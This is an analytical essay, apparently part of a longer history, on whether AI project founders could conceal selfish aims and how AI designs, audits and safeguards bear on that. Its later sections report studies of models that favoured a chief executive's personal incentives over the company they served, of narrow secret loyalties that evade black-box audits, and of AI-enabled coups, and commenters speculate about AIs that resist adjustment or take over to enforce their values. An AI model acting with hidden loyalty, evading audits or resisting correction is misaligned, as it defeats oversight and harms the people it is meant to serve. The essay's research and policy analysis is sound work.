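Lord Acton would have been less forgiving. In the letter of 5 April 1887 that contains his famous sentence about power (reproduced by Econlib), he rejected the historian Mandell Creighton's view that we should presume popes and kings did no wrong. Acton thought any presumption should go against the powerful and grow with their power, because the law so often cannot reach them. He was writing about how to judge the dead, and it would be unfair to presume a living founder guilty of something he has not yet done. But it is fair to expect more caution from him as his power grows. If he knows how easily people deceive themselves, refuses every limit on his control and later abuses that control, he is to blame even if he never lied.

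## Whether a long deception can be kept up and detected

A founder who secretly has selfish aims, unlike one who believes in his mission, has to deceive his colleagues for as long as the work takes. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 gave 2010 as the target for a seed AI, so a liar who joined him then would have expected to pretend for about ten years. He would have had to continue much longer, because nobody met the target. Such a person has to think the pretence is worth the trouble and keep it up without being found out.

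### When a long pretence pays

Pretending has a price. The founder may have to live modestly, give money away, turn down better-paid work and watch what he says. Let c be what a year of this costs him, and T the number of years until the AI is ready. Let p be the chance that his project then succeeds and he can take the gains, and G the amount by which he prefers those gains to what an honest project would have given him. Most people also care less about benefits the longer they have to wait, so let d be the weight he gives to something a year away. If d is 0.95, he values next year's benefits 5% less than this year's. Deceiving people pays if

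d^T × p × G > c × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(T−1))

The left side is what the prize is worth to him today, and the right side is today's value of all the years of pretence.

Suppose we measure everything in years of pretence, so that c is 1. The founder expects to wait ten years, has a one-in-twenty chance of success, discounts the future by 5% a year, and values the extra gain at 500 years of pretence. The expected gain is worth about 15 to him today and the burden of pretending is about 8, so he goes ahead. If he expects to wait twenty years, the expected gain is worth only about 9 and the burden is nearly 13, so he would do better to be honest or do something else.

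The table gives the smallest extra gain that would make the deception worthwhile at the same one-in-twenty chance of success.

| Years of pretence | Discounts by 1% a year | Discounts by 5% a year | Discounts by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103 | 117 | 205 |
| 10 | 211 | 268 | 831 |
| 20 | 445 | 716 | 8,574 |

Keeping up a deception for twenty years takes a great deal of patience, though patience matters little over five. An impulsive person might cheat investors this year but is unlikely to spend two decades running a charity in order to rule the world.

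A gain large enough to outweigh hundreds of years of pretence is less far-fetched than it sounds, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might enjoy the advantage indefinitely. A ten-year deception is worthwhile for someone who discounts the future by 1% a year if the yearly benefit of sole control, compared with living under an honest project, is about twice the burden of a year's pretence. At a 5% discount rate, the benefit must be about 13 times that burden. However, an honest project would also make the developer very rich, and because of diminishing returns to wealth, sole control may add little for someone who only wants comfort. The people with most to gain from a long deception are patient and want power or rank.

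Pretending may also be less of a burden than it looks. The head of a project to save humanity gets interesting work, devoted colleagues and admiration. If he enjoys this more than anything else he could be doing, the burden c is zero or less, and even a small chance of a modest prize is enough reason to keep pretending.

The risk of exposure raises the threshold much as discounting does. If someone has a 5% chance each year of exposing him and ending the scheme, the threshold for the ten-year deception with 5% discounting goes from 268 to about 367, before counting any punishment.

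The calculation also changes over time. With one year left and the same chance of success, the patient egoist needs an extra gain of only about 21, because he has already put in the other nine years. He therefore has less and less reason to give up, and a sincere founder who makes the same calculation late in the project will need a smaller extra gain to justify treachery than he would have needed at the start. So ten years of good behaviour are weaker evidence about the eleventh year than they appear to be.

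### Signals that an egoist would not want to send

Donors might look for what economists call costly signals, acts that are a small sacrifice for an altruist but a large one for an egoist. An altruist who gives away half his salary loses little by his own standards, because he wanted the money to do good anyway. An egoist wanted the money for himself, so he won't give it away if he would lose more than he gains from being trusted.

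Suppose that giving away his salary would leave an egoistic founder ten units worse off by his own values, but the trust it earned would attract enough staff and money to raise his chance of success from 1% to 5%. If his extra gain from winning is 100 units, the added trust is worth four units to him, and he keeps his salary. If the gain is 1,000, the trust is worth 40, and he gives the money away as readily as an altruist would. A large enough prize would also make him accept low pay, a small flat or years of dull work. Donors could demand bigger sacrifices, but an honest founder has to live on something and may be unable to make them.

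Some commitments would stop a founder from using a successful AI for selfish ends. He might let a board dismiss him, give outsiders access to the code, or sign a contract that forbids private use of the AI. If the commitment holds, the size of the possible gain makes no difference, because he can't collect it. But he may be able to fill the board with friends, close the code again or renegotiate the contract. If an egoist thinks he has an 80% chance of escaping a commitment, making it reduces his expected gain from success by only a fifth. If it also raises his project's chance of success from 1% to 5%, his chance of getting what he wants is 4%, four times what it would be if he refused.

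The best-known commitment of this kind is the nonprofit organisation. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why people trust nonprofits. Customers often can't judge what they are buying, such as emergency hospital treatment or nursing home care for a parent, and an owner who keeps the profits is tempted to skimp. A nonprofit may pay salaries but may not distribute profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating. Hansmann called the customers' difficulty "contract failure". Donors who pay for a safe Singularity face an extreme form of it, because they can't examine the result until it is too late to complain.

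Hansmann's account can hold even if the founder is selfish. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) derived conditions under which "completely self-interested entrepreneurs" would choose the nonprofit form. The entrepreneur gives up his profits and can take only perks, such as a nicer office or an easier job, which he values less than cash. In return, customers pay more and donors give more, because they know he has less to gain by cheating.

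Suppose an entrepreneur values a dollar of perks at 50 cents, and cutting corners would save $100,000 but involve effort and worry he would pay $60,000 to avoid. If he owned an ordinary company, he would cut the corners and come out ahead. If he ran a nonprofit, he could take the savings only as perks worth $50,000 to him, so he would not. But if the same effort saved $100 million, he would cut the corners in either case. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form also becomes less attractive to the entrepreneur as the business becomes more profitable, and it reassures people only if he can't collect the money later by converting to an ordinary company. American hospitals have made such conversions, though the law restricts what happens to the profits.

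The rule against distributing profits was meant for money, so it would not stop the founder of an AI project from building a superintelligence that obeys him. He could follow the rule fully, draw a small salary and still end up with everything, and after a hard takeoff no court could make him give it back.

Scholars disagree about how well the nonprofit form works, even for ordinary services. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that a manager who can't take profits may still give bad service because bad service takes less work, and that the form costs an untrustworthy and inefficient provider even less to adopt than it costs an honest one. If so, the form fails as a costly signal. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits also control businesses such as the brewer Carlsberg and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose customers can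 judge the product for themselves. They think a shared purpose can replace shareholder supervision, partly because it motivates employees.

Their theory implies that a noble purpose gives a concealed egoist hard-working staff who need little watching, which makes the cover story more valuable. It also implies that people who joined for the mission are the most likely to object if he betrays it, though that helps only if they notice in time and still have the power to stop him.

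### Whether somebody would talk

Many people dismiss large conspiracies on the ground that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula, mainly to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. If N people know a secret, and each has a chance q of exposing it in any given year, by accident or on purpose, the chance L that it comes out within t years is

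L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − q)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − q)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of exposure, and the rest of the formula converts it into the chance of exposure over the whole period.

He estimated q from three scandals that insiders exposed. The lowest figure, about 4.09 in a million, came from the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of the internet, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from bad forensic science at the FBI. The table applies both rates to a twenty-year secret.

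| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 99% |

At the lower estimate, ten insiders give a yearly exposure rate of about 0.0000409, or about a 0.08% chance of exposure over twenty years. With a thousand insiders, the yearly rate is about 0.0041 and the twenty-year chance is about 8%.

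Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the paper, limits the original formula to cases where the number of insiders stays the same. If the number varies, the risk has to be added up over time. These examples assume a constant number, so they stand, but the correction matters for a project that grows. If a founder starts alone and tells one more person the secret each year, after twenty years he has run about the same risk as if ten people had known from the beginning.

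The leak rates are much less reliable than the formula. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, though he thought far fewer knew, because he wanted to be generous to the conspirators. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and a secret kept by ten insiders would have about an 8% chance of exposure over twenty years instead of 0.08%. The rates may also be too high, because all three secrets came out and the ones that never did can't be included. Grimes admitted this, but he thought his cautious assumptions more than made up for it.

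In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argued that Grimes's three cases were too different to support a general rate, and that Grimes was wrong to assume any leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Before Snowden released documents, a telephone technician and two NSA employees had already tried to reveal parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect. Hagen also drew on the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. The truth about a founder might come out a year after he has taken control, when it would be too late to help.

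Grimes and Hagen were both writing about groups, but a founder who means to keep the AI for himself need not tell anyone. Grimes thought that secrets last mainly because few people know them. The founder's secret is only an intention, so there may be no document to leak. He might carelessly mention it to a friend or write it in a diary, but the table's figures for a single insider come from large public agencies, so they are very weak evidence of how often people reveal their intentions in these ways.

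A deceptive developer will find it harder to hide his aims when he has to act on them. Somebody has to give the AI goals that favour him, or at least leave out the safeguards that would prevent such goals. If he can do this alone, the secret may last until the end. If four engineers have to review every change to the AI's goals, he must deceive or recruit all four, and each would have concrete evidence to show an outsider. Requiring this review makes the danger easier to detect even if nobody ever learns his earlier intentions.

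### How common such people are

Psychologists have counted people with psychopathic traits, such as charm, lying, manipulation and lack of remorse, including in companies, but they have not counted concealed egoists. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, assessed 203 managers and other professionals at seven American firms using the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. A rater scores each person on twenty items, normally from an interview and records, for a total of up to 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. Nine of the 203, about one in 23, scored 25 or more.

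People with more of these traits made a better impression than their work deserved. Their companies tended to rate them higher for charisma, strategic thinking and communication, but lower for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. That combination would be useful to someone who has to win over donors long before he has anything to show them.

The sample was not random, however. The firms had chosen these people for management training because they saw promise in them. Babiak, a consultant to all seven firms, did the scoring himself. He discussed some of the scores with Hare, but nobody rated the participants independently. Nine people is also a small number, so the true rate among managers like these could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 8%.

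Estimates of psychopathy in the general population depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated a prevalence of 4.5% overall, but only 1.2% when researchers used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. Rates were higher in samples from organisations than among students or the general community. One of the organisational samples produced a figure publicised by the Australian Psychological Society, that 21% of 261 supply-chain professionals had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits. That study used a self-report questionnaire with a threshold that roughly 7% of ordinary people would be expected to reach. The participants worked in purchasing and supply, so the figure is not evidence about chief executives, let alone founders.

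Notorious fraudsters may not fit the description either. Günter Stahl and two co-authors applied the checklist to six chief executives involved in some of the largest corporate frauds. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* reports that the study found little support for the cliché of the psychopath in a pinstriped suit. Six cases can't settle the question, but they give reason to doubt that someone who deceives people on a huge scale must have an abnormal personality.

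Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider the most dangerous people to be those missing from the statistics. They define malevolence by high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism, which means manipulating others for one's own ends. A psychopath usually gets a diagnosis after he commits a crime or his life falls apart. Someone equally callous but with good self-control avoids both, and may deliberately present the opposite of his real character. Such people are also patient enough to benefit from a long deception. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as "selfless visionaries".

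Althaus and Baumann worry that a malevolent person could use an obedient superintelligence to rule permanently. They also think that malevolent people take more risks, so they would be more likely to ignore warning signs and lose control of an AI by accident. But they concede that most of the evidence linking leaders' personalities to such dangers is fairly weak, and that historians may look harder for bad traits in leaders who did great harm. Malevolence also differs somewhat from concealed egoism. A founder who wants to own the world and treat everyone kindly may not be cruel, so he could pass a test for sadism.

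One proposal is for psychologists to develop tests of character that nobody can cheat. Questionnaires and interviews are easy to cheat. Former colleagues know more, but a deceptive developer may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but researchers would have to calibrate them on known psychopaths, who are mostly the ones who got caught.

Even a good test would give many false alarms. Suppose 4% of founders are concealed egoists, and a test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 founders, it would flag 36 of the 40 egoists and 96 innocent people, so only about 27% of those flagged would be egoists. If the true share of egoists were 1.2%, that figure would fall to about 10%. A pass would be more informative, since only about one in 200 of those who passed would be an egoist at the 4% rate. But that holds only if the test works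 on people who have prepared for it. If skilled deceivers pass as often as honest people do, a pass is no evidence that a founder isn't a skilled deceiver.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the best-documented recent case of a rich founder whose altruism people came to doubt. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. As a student in about 2012, he met the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested that he could help more people by earning a lot and giving it away. He took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave much of his salary to charity. He started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By 2022 his foundation was paying for work on pandemics and AI safety, among other things.

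FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. Alameda had been using it. A year later, a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages, which she then published in *Vox*, whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was not all of it, but a lot. He also described a game in which people say the right things so everyone will like them. Taken at face value, this is close to a confession that his altruism was a cover story.

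But Bankman-Fried may have been confessing that he had hidden his view of ethical rules, rather than a selfish aim. When Piper reminded him that he had once said people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, he told her that this wasn't really true. Someone who sincerely wanted to help the world, but privately thought that honesty was for lesser people, would also have been putting up a front when he talked about ethics. Bankman-Fried was also writing in disgrace and may have preferred to look cynical rather than foolish.

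The trial gave some support to this second reading. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, pleaded guilty and testified against him. She said he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by how much good they do overall, and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into this. She also said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning would make the world more than twice as good. A purely selfish man should refuse that bet, since he would die too. But he could have said these things without believing them, and he had reasons to want the respect of Ellison, who was herself an effective altruist.

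Ellison also testified that the company had provided more expensive cars before Bankman-Fried drove the Toyota he was known for, and that he suggested switching to cheaper ones because they would be better for their image. If she was right, he was knowingly signaling modesty, and the cost was trivial for a company that investors valued at $32 billion. An altruist might have done the same to attract more money for good causes.

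Sam Bankman-Fried's years at Jane Street are better evidence of early sincerity. He gave away a large part of his salary, which a selfish person would be reluctant to do, and in 2014 he could hardly have foreseen a fortune in cryptocurrency. Yet the giving later benefited him, because effective altruists supplied much of Alameda's early staff and capital, partly because he had proved himself to be one of them. Nobody can tell from the donations alone whether he meant them as gifts or as an investment.

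Later accounts have not settled whether Sam Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere. Michael Lewis, who spent many months with him before and after FTX collapsed, wrote in *Going Infinite* (2023) that Bankman-Fried had reasoned about morality in a calculating way since his youth. Lewis also wrote that Bankman-Fried had trained himself to make the facial expressions other people expected. That would be useful to someone hiding selfish aims, but also to any awkward person who wanted to get on with his colleagues. Judge Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand and thought he had wanted great political influence, but an altruist who trusted his own judgement would have wanted that influence too.

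The jury in Sam Bankman-Fried's trial did not have to decide whether his altruism was sincere. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to deceive people about their money, which he could have done for his own sake or for the sake of future generations. He may have been a fraud from the beginning, or a sincere utilitarian who thought theft was justified. He may also have been sincere at Jane Street and changed as he grew richer, perhaps deceiving himself along the way. In each case, he could have left much the same record of donations, speeches and missing money.

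The way the FTX fraud came to light fits Grimes's reasoning about small groups. Three of Sam Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, who later pleaded guilty, knew about at least part of it, and none of them exposed it before the company collapsed. The collapse began when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet and a rival exchange announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's own digital token, which frightened customers. Many of Alameda's managers and staff had already quit in 2018, and *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had told leading effective altruists that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. As in Hagen's examples, people had talked, but they lacked the proof or influence to stop him.

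At FTX, the missing money would have been much easier to discover than Sam Bankman-Fried's motives. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier managed the remains of Enron, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. A very small group had run everything, without a proper board or reliable accounts. Investors could have asked about the board before they put in nearly $2 billion, and the answer would have been just as worrying if Bankman-Fried's motives had been good.

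## How far the makers' motives would shape the AI

Nobody could tell from Sam Bankman-Fried's donations what he really wanted, and donors to an AI project may know even less about its founder. SIAI hoped to design an AI that would turn out the same whatever its founder wanted. If it could, a founder's secret selfishness would matter much less.

### An AI that corrects its teachers

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky promised that a finished Friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. It would believe the programmers no more readily than it believed other people, and give their morality no more weight. He wanted a mind that, like Martin Luther King, could think about right and wrong for itself, rather than a robot that took orders.

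At first, however, an AI can learn what is good only from its programmers. If the code defines "good" as whatever they type, a typing error or a lie changes what the AI counts as good. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat their statements as evidence about something outside itself, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. It could then conclude that a particular statement was wrong.

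Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that directs traffic. Its programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles an hour. Then they say, with very little confidence, that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. An AI that only obeyed would accept this, but one that had been looking for the rule behind the earlier statements would still think 40 more likely. Yudkowsky called the second response a tiny amount of programmer independence.

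To become more independent of its programmers, the AI has to learn why they say what they say. Suppose a programmer calls a policy moral, and the AI works out that his belief rests on a principle of fairness and a factual mistake. The AI keeps the principle, corrects the mistake and may reach a different conclusion about the policy. It would examine demands for special treatment in the same way. Yudkowsky imagined someone proposing that the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as other people's. An AI that had learned the human habit of asking for reasons would look for a relevant difference between these people and everyone else, and would reject the proposal if it found none. A rule that the founder's wishes count a billion times as much as anyone else's should fail the same test.

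On Yudkowsky's theory, hypocrisy would even help. People usually defend what they want by appealing to principles their listeners share, because "look out for John Doe" persuades only John Doe. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn these justifications instead of the decisions they excuse, even if the speaker was rationalising. A selfish developer who kept up his altruistic cover story in front of the AI would therefore be a fairly good teacher, since he would be giving it principles that condemn him.

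Yudkowsky defined programmer independence more exactly by dividing a person into three layers. The bottom layer is the mental machinery that practically all humans share. The middle layer holds differences of degree, such as how strongly someone feels a particular emotion. The top layer holds each person's own beliefs and memories. The AI's final morality should rest on the two lower layers and take nothing from the programmers' top layer.

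Selfishness is part of the machinery that humans share, but Yudkowsky expected it to cancel out. The combined wishes of six billion people who each favour themselves favour nobody in particular, whereas their wishes for fair treatment all point the same way. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser. If 95% of people think equal shares are fair, and each of the other 5% thinks he should own the whole Solar System, the 5% have no effect on the result because they disagree even with each other.

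### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a more definite proposal for the AI's goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with the difference between what a person asks for and what he wants. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to make this kind of correction for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

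The part about the people we wish we were matters most for selfishness. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has invented the excuse. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because the person he hopes to become would be horrified by it. It would treat a self-deceived founder the same way, leaving out the ambition he would disown but keeping the altruism he believes in. A founder who was quite comfortable with his ambition would keep it, but his volition would be only one of the six billion that the AI considered.

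Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes were, not only on how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky intended the whole arrangement as a starting point, which humanity's predicted wishes could replace. Within two days he decided that some of these rules about agreement might not belong even in the starting point.

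Yudkowsky thought that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. To find a design that rivals could accept, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who honestly feared making a mistake and asked themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless. They might persuade him to consult the person he would be if he were wiser, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Islam. The al-Qaeda programmers should then take the same advice themselves. Yudkowsky, who more or less fit the description of the American programmer, tried to follow it too.

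This removes much of the motive for fighting, but only among people who believe what the makers say about the AI. The makers might also fight each other, even if none of them were selfish. Commenters on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's December 2008 list of positions, asked what a team would do if one member threatened to go public unless the others changed the design. Another commenter thought that a programmer who cared enough to keep the secret would also care enough to kill someone who was about to get the design wrong.

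Even if the programmers did everything they promised, the result might not be altruistic, because Yudkowsky's design protects humanity from the programmers' selfishness but not from selfishness among people in general. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity is nice, even after the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes. The other 80% might vote to exclude the 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He added that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

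He did allow the programmers an off switch. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try a different design, but he thought they should stop after about three attempts. He calculated that choosing among three designs would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen designs would give them four bits, and he compared picking the one that suited them best to gerrymandering.

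On the same scale, picking out one person from six billion takes about 33 bits. A team that kept to Yudkowsky's limit could therefore do very little to favour one of its members by choosing between designs. But a programmer can supply all 33 bits by typing his own name into the code.

### The maker who leaves it out

The maker decides whether to build any of these protections. An egoist could build an AI that serves him and ignores what everyone else would want. Yudkowsky's own theory suggests that such an AI would go on serving its maker, because he argued that an AI would use its current goals to judge any proposed change to them. Gandhi could have decided to become evil, but he had a reason not to, since he cared about people and could see that it would hurt them. An AI that cared only about its maker would have the same kind of reason not to start caring about the rest of us.

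The design in *Creating Friendly AI* depends on honest programmers, who are good sources of information about morality only if they give the job "their honest best shot". The AI also has to start with a belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad. Yudkowsky thought the source of this belief should not matter so long as the AI had it, but a selfish programmer might not put it in.

The design offers some resistance to a programmer who builds it properly and then lies to it. Yudkowsky considered an AI that suspects its programmers of lying, of being deluded or of caring only about their own species. Their reassurance should not settle the matter, because liars would offer it too. If the AI concludes that they lied, it can discount everything they said in support of the lie. An egoist therefore could not safely build the real design and rely on persuading it later to serve him. He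 would have to alter the design, and honest colleagues might find the change. Outsiders would find it harder to detect, since Yudkowsky doubted that inspectors could tell how honestly programmers had taught an AI.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look past a programmer's words to the reasons behind them. This is a problem if the programmer is really building the AI to serve himself, because an AI that understood him perfectly would discover that. Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to become what a "normative" human would have built, meaning roughly a person free of the errors and excuses that his own principles condemn. But the programmer also has to install that standard, and an egoist could instead tell the AI to follow his actual intentions.

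*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mentions an egoist called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky had noticed that critics always objected on Dennis's behalf and never asked for the world themselves. When people advise him about the AI, he deletes their names from the advice before reading it, and he thought that no general rule they could then recommend would have him listen to Dennis. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Yudkowsky should take Dennis's views into account, but it doesn't help if Dennis is writing the code. When Yudkowsky asked whether rival projects would have anything to fight over, he began by supposing that "we filter out" the projects run by Dennises, and did not explain how.

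He did not spend longer on Dennis because he expected well-meaning young researchers with venture capital to destroy the world before any terrorist could, with the same outcome. In 2008 he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that good intentions were "not only common, they're cheap". He thought the important question was whether anyone understood how easily a single mistake could be fatal, rather than who was good or evil. That is a strong reason to ignore developers' motives while they cannot get what they intend, but it becomes weaker as they learn how.

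### Adding motive to error

A simple formula shows how much weaker. Let a be the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, s the chance that the makers are covertly selfish, and h the chance that selfish control would ruin the outcome. Suppose also that honest makers who get what they intend always produce a safe Singularity. Then

total risk = (1 − a) + a × s × h

The first part, 1 − a, is the chance that the AI does not do what its makers intend, in which case their motives make no difference. The second part is the chance that it does what they intend, that they are selfish, and that their selfishness ruins the outcome. The table's figures rest on two assumptions: one project in ten has covertly selfish makers (s = 0.1), and half of those would ruin the outcome (h = 0.5).

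| Chance that the AI does what its makers intend | Risk from error | Risk from motive | Total risk | Motive's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.905 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 0.0595 | 83% |

Nobody knows the true values of s and h, but the pattern is the same for other values. As developers get better at controlling AI, the danger from selfish makers rises towards a ceiling of s × h, which is 5% in this example. Motive becomes a larger danger than error once a exceeds 1/(1 + s × h), or about 95%.

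The formula also suggests where effort would do the most good. Raising a by one percentage point always lowers the total risk by 0.95 points. Lowering s by one point lowers it by only 0.05 points when a is 0.1, but by 0.45 points when a is 0.9. So even when developers are quite good at controlling AI, making that control one point more reliable does about as much good as making founders as a group two points more honest. This comparison leaves out cost, and a rule about who may control the AI could be much cheaper than a scientific discovery.

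Nobody can measure *a* for a superintelligence before one exists, and opinions vary enormously. Yudkowsky's pessimism implies a value near zero for most projects. He expected that, by default, people with shallow insight would build an AI whose values might drift as it improved itself and would then freeze forever.

Experiments on existing models give some idea of how control can fail. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models from different laboratories advised a fictional company on investments that would cost money at once and pay off later. Each model reported to a chief executive. The researchers concluded that the models acted to benefit the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the expense of the company they were supposed to serve. Advising a fictional company is very different from helping someone seize power. But presumably no developer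 intended this loyalty, so the result suggests that some errors favor particular people. The formula assumes that an AI that escapes its makers' intentions is equally bad for everyone. If models tend to side with whoever is above them, a selfish boss could benefit from a fault he did not cause.

### AI-enabled coups

In the early years, most people on the lists who worried about an AI obeying the wrong person were thinking about a hypothetical AI. By 2025, researchers were studying the risk. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assessed the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They thought leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials were the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Some of these people would openly want more power, so the paper covers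 more than concealed egoism.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, since soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can refuse to cooperate, and workers can strike. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove the need for anyone's consent. Crocker expected his altruism to fade once he no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Such systems would put a leader in that position well before he became a superintelligence.

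Davidson and colleagues described three dangers: AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, they might be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public, or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's. A developer hiding selfish aims would be most interested in secret loyalty, because the AI would then help conceal those aims. He might also need very few accomplices, and if AI systems have replaced the staff, there may be no employees left who could expose him.

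Testing the finished system may not expose a developer's selfish aims. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits that examine only a model's behaviour can miss a narrow hidden loyalty. To rule one out, an inspector would also have to know how the developers trained the model and who could have interfered.

*AI-enabled coups* proposes safeguards that reflect this, including audits for secret loyalties, openness about what the systems can do, monitoring of AI activity for suspicious behaviour, and security that prevents insiders from tampering with training. Developers and governments would have to put these in place before AI systems could meaningfully help with a coup. None requires anyone to judge a founder's character, which is an advantage if founders can fake good character.

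Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that a founder with enough authority could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power. They answered that no leader can remove government oversight on his own, and that other safeguards would be harder to remove if people understood the reasons for them. They also suggested that a leader might never think of seizing power unless he saw a clear opportunity. That seems right for a sincere founder whose aims change, and the existence of safeguards may be enough to keep him from trying. But a founder who has planned for years will be looking for an opportunity, so the safeguards have to be able to stop him.

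Readers of the report raised other problems. A government that fears a coup may put its own allies in charge of the laboratories and race faster against its rivals. One reader replied that only one small group can win such a contest, and allies may betray each other, so it is wiser for everyone to cooperate on prevention. Another agreed but wrote that some leaders do not see this, and pointed to the dictatorships of doubtful loyalty that both superpowers supported during the Cold War. A different reader feared hackers as much as leaders, because a trusted group may be tiny while many people are trying to break in. Another pointed out that preventing a coup still leaves most of humanity without a say. If one government lawfully controls an AI powerful enough to run the world, everyone outside that country depends on its goodwill. He suggested that the United Nations should control it.

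### Obedience or good values

The discussion also revived the dispute about programmer independence. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that an AI with some idea of a good purpose would resist anyone who tried to subvert it, including an engineer who tried to make it install him as absolute ruler. He therefore asked why developers should ever train a version that obeys every instruction. Someone replied that the suggestion was plausible, and that developers could make obedient versions for particular tests and then delete them.

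Another commenter agreed that an AI with good values, or one that followed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would not help a small group seize power. But he thought it could lock everyone into a mistake, because nobody could change its values if they turned out to be terrible. Since people will always disagree about values, he also expected such an AI to take over the world to enforce its own. He wanted humans to be able to adjust the AI, and thought only an AI that follows its users' intentions would allow this.

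Both sides have identified a real danger. If people can adjust the AI, somebody has to decide who may do it, and a selfish founder will try to make sure that he can. An AI that nobody can adjust is safe from his later temptations, but the makers' first attempt has to be good enough to last forever. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this choice by letting humanity's predicted wishes determine how the AI is rewritten, so that people could correct it without giving any one person control. That would avoid both dangers if it worked, but the AI would have to predict those wishes correctly, and the maker would have to want it to do so.

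The first commenter suggested a more gradual approach. Developers already train models to refuse to help build a bomb, and they could also train them to refuse to help with a coup. He expected these refusals to turn into something more like values as the models became more capable and learned to resist cleverer attempts at subversion. This would also make a selfish founder's task harder, because his colleagues would already have trained the model to refuse him, though it would not stop him from training another.

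### How bad selfish control would be

The value of h depends on what an egoist would do after he had won. The optimistic view is that the owner of an obedient superintelligence could make everybody healthy and rich with a single instruction, while giving up almost nothing himself. He would only have to wish other people slightly more good than harm, as most selfish people probably do. But a few are cruel, and a cruel owner who lived forever might make other people suffer forever.

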